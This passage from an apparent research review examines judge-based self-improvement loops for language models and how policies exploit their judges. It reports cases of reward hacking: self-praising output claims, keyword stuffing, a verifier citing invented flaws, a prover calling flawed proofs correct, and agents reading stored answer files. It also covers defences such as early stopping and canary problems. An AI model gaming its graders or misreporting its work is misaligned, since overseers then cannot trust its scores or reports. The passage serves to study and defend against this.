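A model can also judge itself without reading its answers critically. In one common method, the model answers a problem several times, and training rewards the answers that agree with the majority. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, show why this works at first and then fails. If p is the probability of the majority answer, optimising fully against this reward gives a new probability p′ with

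$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = e^{1/\beta}\,\frac{p}{1-p},$$

where β is the price of moving away from the current policy. With β = 1, an answer that starts at 40% would rise to 64%, 83% and 93% over three rounds. (Real training moves only part of the way at each update.) The calculation is the same whether the majority answer is right or wrong, so training makes the model surer of its first opinion without testing it.

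The researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base in this way on about 17,000 maths problems. It initially did as well as a model trained on the correct answers, then got worse while its reward kept rising. They tried five rewards based on the model's votes or confidence and varied the main training settings for each. Nearly every combination ended in decline, and the most stable one they found lasted about 1,000 steps.

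Training on fewer problems prevented the collapse. Over 600 steps, models trained on 32 or 128 problems stayed stable, while those trained on 512 or more got worse. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* attributes this to how little the policy changed on small sets, only 0.057 nats with 32 problems. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) cites Ding's related explanation that the collapse comes from many problems sharing the same parameters. Under either explanation, a small set of problems seems to make this method safe by limiting what the policy learns, so the method is more useful for adapting a model to a particular test than for long-run improvement.

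Self-judging was more stable when the model could check its answers. He and colleagues also had Qwen3 models check their own solutions to Countdown puzzles. Around step 200, the rewards began to agree less with the true results, apparently because the policy was exploiting the judge. Agreement then partly recovered, and the share of puzzles solved rose throughout. This is one of the few observed cases of a loop recovering from exploitation without new labels, and it fits the argument that judging is easier when checking an answer takes only a few calculations. But the smaller base model succeeded with only one of two judging prompts, while its instruction-tuned version succeeded with both.

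### Judges that learn between rounds

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) comes closest to measuring damage and repair directly. In each of four rounds, a policy with 410 million parameters wrote pairs of answers to 1,000 requests, and a gold judge with 7 billion parameters picked the better answer in each pair. The researchers used the judge's choices to train a new reward model with 70 or 160 million parameters, then trained the policy against that model for 6,000 steps.

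In the first round, the policy's gold score fell below zero once the policy had moved about 200 nats from its starting point, but by the fourth round the score stayed positive at that distance. The repairs therefore reduced overoptimisation, but the gains became small after the third round, and some overoptimisation remained in every training setup tested.

Keeping the comparisons from all earlier rounds worked better than using only the latest ones, probably because the judge had more data. The scaling law that Aouad and colleagues proposed may help explain why the benefit faded. Under it, going from 1,000 to 4,000 comparisons raises the achievable gain by only about 10%, and each further round of 1,000 adds less. But the law doesn't account for the extra value of comparisons drawn from the latest policy's answers.

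Policies that were reset to their original weights at the start of every round did best. Those that continued from the previous round's weights overoptimised again in the second round and never recovered, even though the judge kept improving. Wolf and colleagues think this happened partly because the policy's answers had become too uniform for further training to change them much. Resetting avoids this problem but discards what the policy has learned, which self-supervised improvement is supposed to accumulate.

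#### Labels from the way answers are made

The gold judge in that experiment supplied 1,000 new labels per round, but self-supervised improvement has no such source. Chu and colleagues try to derive labels from how the answers were produced. In their system, a challenger writes difficult tasks, a solver answers them, and a judge scores the answers. The judge then learns from pairs of answers in which one should be better because of how it was produced. In some pairs, the solver wrote the preferred answer and the challenger, which hasn't been trained to answer tasks, wrote the other. In the rest, the preferred answer combines the solver's solutions to several smaller tasks, and the other is its attempt to answer in one go.

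With a 4-billion-parameter solver, average scores rose through all ten rounds, gaining 9.5 points on tasks with checkable answers and 11.2 points on open-ended ones. With the judge frozen, progress stopped after about three rounds, and the final scores were 1.7 and 4.4 points lower. Two competing methods that don't train a judge peaked in the second round. Training with a frozen judge therefore achieved most of the total gain, but retraining the judge made the improvement last longer.

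The labels were less reliable than their construction suggests. Claude Opus 4.8, comparing the same pairs, preferred the solver's answer to the challenger's 88% of the time in the first round but only about 66% later, when the tasks had become harder for both. It preferred the combined answers only 21% of the time at first, so most of those labels were initially backwards. From the fourth round on, it preferred them more than half the time, and later 70 to 80%. A loop can evidently tolerate a large share of bad labels, at least when another source of labels is better.

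The ten rounds included only 150 training steps for the solver, 15 per round, whereas the policies that fooled gpt-oss-120b with invented rules took at least 700 steps to do so. Chu and colleagues also chose when to stop by watching benchmark scores, which a developer without answer keys or an outside judge couldn't do. Their judge began as a reward model that other researchers had trained on preference data, so the loop's starting point depended on outside labels.

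#### Labels from extra checking

In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) at the Chinese company DeepSeek used a retrained-judge loop to produce one of the strongest results so far. They trained a verifier to score proofs 0, 0.5 or 1, using mathematicians' scores as labels. They soon noticed that the verifier could earn full reward by giving a flawed proof the right score but citing flaws that didn't exist. So they trained a second check, called meta-verification, to decide whether the flaws the verifier reports are real.

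The verifier's scores then served as rewards for a model that writes proofs. As the proofs improved, their remaining errors became harder to find, and the researchers needed labels for these proofs to retrain the verifier. They had the verifier analyse each proof many times and used meta-verification to discard false objections. If enough of the analyses that gave the lowest score survived, the proof received that score. If no analysis found a genuine flaw, the proof counted as correct, and unclear cases were discarded or sent to experts. In the last two iterations, this procedure replaced human labelling entirely, and its labels agreed well with experts' judgments in spot checks.

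Mathematicians judged that the final model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. That result would be very unlikely if the policy had thoroughly exploited the verifier during training. But Shao and colleagues started with expert labels and don't report how the verifier's false-positive rate changed between iterations, so the result doesn't show how much the automated rounds contributed.

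The method in effect uses a slow, compute-intensive judge, which analyzes each proof repeatedly, to train a fast one. If each analysis has almost no chance of detecting a flaw, the slow judge will usually miss it. The procedure then labels the proof as correct and trains the next verifier to accept similar ones. The loop may therefore entrench weaknesses that the slow judge almost never detects, though it can repair those it detects occasionally.

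The experiment also gives a reason to keep the proof writer and the verifier separate. When the researchers asked an early version of the proof writer to write a proof and assess it in the same response, it tended to claim the proof was correct even when the dedicated verifier easily found errors. They had to train it specifically to assess its own work honestly.

#### Changing the judge's instructions

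Developers can also repair a judge without changing its weights. *EvoLM* (2026) keeps the judge fixed and trains another model to write better grading criteria, alternating between training that model and training the policy. In *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), a policy that predicted how software would respond learned to add claims such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated", which raised its scores without making its predictions more accurate. The developers changed the scoring so that self-praise earned nothing in parts of the output that had only one correct answer. This kind of repair takes little work once someone has noticed the exploit.

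Other attempts have gone less well. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes several months of running loops that rewrite an agent's instructions and keep the versions with the best scores. One loop ended up with instructions to include certain keywords in every explanation, because the judge favoured them. The judge's acceptance rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent became no better at finding defects.

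Wahi also tried to improve a judge that rated code quality from 1 to 5. After tuning on 15 sets of code rated by senior engineers, the judge matched their ratings 80% of the time. Across all 54 sets, it matched the reference ratings only 51.9% of the time. If it still matched 80% of the ratings for the 15 tuning sets, it matched about 41% for the other 39. The judge may have generalised better than these figures suggest, because another language model rated those 39 sets and some of the disagreements could be that model's mistakes.

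Over six rounds of revised instructions, the judge matched the given ratings on 25, 24, 25, 24, 23 and finally 28 of the 54 sets. Four rounds of stricter definitions and extra rules did not increase the number of matches. The gain in the last round came from making the judge explain its reasons before giving a rating instead of afterwards. In terms of the simple model, μ was close to zero for most of this process, even though people with access to labels were trying to raise it.

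### What the stabilisers cost and assume

Making a judge answer first, or adding a critic as in debate, mainly lowers λ by making the judge harder to fool in any one round. Four other measures address what happens over longer training:

| Measure | Main cost | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping early | Any further improvement, plus labels to find the right moment | The developer can tell when true quality peaks |
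| A little ground truth | Correct labels for a small share of problems | Exploits also show up on the labelled problems |
| Retraining the judge | New labels, or much more checking, in every round | The new labels correct more mistakes than they add |
| Limiting the policy's drift | Slower improvement, and perhaps a ceiling on it | Good answers lie closer to the starting policy than exploits do |

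Adding a small amount of ground truth seems to be the most efficient way to keep training stable, though the evidence is limited. Besides the test with 1% of problems, it includes *Reinforcement Learning-based Semi-supervised Knowledge Distillation with LLM-as-a-Judge* (Shen, Tu and Wang, 2026), which trained small models on correct answers where these were available and on a larger model's verdicts elsewhere. The paper reports that the correct answers helped to stabilise the judge's reward. Models with less than a billion parameters scored 5 to 10 points higher on maths with the combination than with correct answers alone, while a model with 6.7 billion parameters gained about 1.5 points.

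In both studies, the labelled problems closely resembled the unlabelled ones. In research, a developer might have answers only for the easier problems, but policies seem to exploit judges more on hard ones. If a policy uses an exploit only when it can't find a solution, the labelled problems might never reveal it. The labels also have to be correct. In one of Wahi's loops, a software error had labelled a contract as compliant even though it lacked legally required tax clauses. The loop then deleted the agent's correct rules about tax, because they now counted as mistakes.

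Retraining takes more resources, but it is the only one of these measures that directly improves the judge. The survey *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) describes a project in which robots learned two tasks over two rounds. Updating the reward model between rounds raised the final success rate by 8 to 12 percentage points compared with leaving it unchanged. In another project it describes, an AI agent revised a judge's criteria whenever the policy stopped improving, and human experts settled disputed cases. The judge's correlation with human ratings rose from 0.55 to 0.85. In most of these successes, people, physical results or extra computation supplied information that the existing judge lacked.

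#### Limits on drift

A KL budget can limit either how far the policy moves from the original or how far it moves in each round. If the budget is K nats from the original policy, the total gain is at most about σ√(2K) under the bound that Aouad and colleagues proved, no matter how many rounds follow or how good the judge becomes.

A budget for each round avoids this ceiling but lets drift accumulate, possibly faster than the number of rounds suggests. If answer quality follows a normal distribution and each round shifts its average by the same amount, the KL divergence from the start grows with the square of the number of rounds. Ten rounds of 2 nats each would then take the policy 200 nats from its starting point, not 20. In experiments by Wolf and colleagues, policies that weren't reset to their original weights began later rounds far from where they started. A stronger KL penalty can delay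 collapse, but He and colleagues found that varying the penalty didn't prevent it.

#### Stopping without labels

Early stopping seems to be the simplest measure, since it requires no change to the judge or the training method, but it needs a signal other than the judge's score, which keeps rising after true quality has peaked. Testing the policy on new problems doesn't help if the same judge scores them, because a persuasive style usually works there too. Wahi's largest test has this weakness. Scores rose by 11.1 points on 81 training cases and by 10.5 points, or two cases, on 19 held-out ones. The similar gains suggest that the agent hadn't just memorised the training cases, but a language model scored both sets.

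Earlier runs are also an unreliable guide to when to stop. Raychev and colleagues saw policies peak anywhere from step 130 to the end of training, depending on the policy's size and the judge. In a long loop, the developer has to stop in time in every round. The chances multiply, as they do with chains of overseers, so a 95% chance of stopping in time in each round gives about a 60% chance of doing so ten times in a row.

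A small set of labelled problems can reveal a collapse in accuracy but not a slow decline. If a policy's accuracy peaks at 70%, a developer needs about 170 labelled problems to detect a fall of ten percentage points at two standard errors, and about 1,900 to detect a fall of three points, assuming the two measurements are independent. A developer with 170 labelled problems who compared each policy only with the previous one could miss a three-point fall in every round while the judge's scores rose steadily. Comparing each policy with the original as well would reveal the accumulated loss sooner.

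Some proposed warning signs need fewer labels. One is the likelihood signal that Mahmoud and colleagues tested, but it can't reveal bad grading criteria. Another, proposed by He and colleagues, is the step at which reward accuracy falls below 1%, which is mainly meant to predict which models will benefit from ordinary reinforcement learning. They say this requires no labels, but they define reward accuracy by comparison with the true rewards. A policy is also far past its peak by the time accuracy falls that low.

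Problems that nobody can solve honestly, which Wahi calls canary cases, might give a warning with less work. In one test, agents scored 100% on 47 contract cases, including one that was impossible by accident. They had found the expected answers in stored files, and they scored 68.1% without access to those files. A developer could similarly watch for judge hacking by mixing impossible problems into the training set. The judge would be wrong to accept any answer that doesn't point out that the problem has no solution, so a rising acceptance rate for such answers would suggest that the policy had found an exploit. This method would miss any exploit that works only on solvable problems, such as a small error in an otherwise sound proof.
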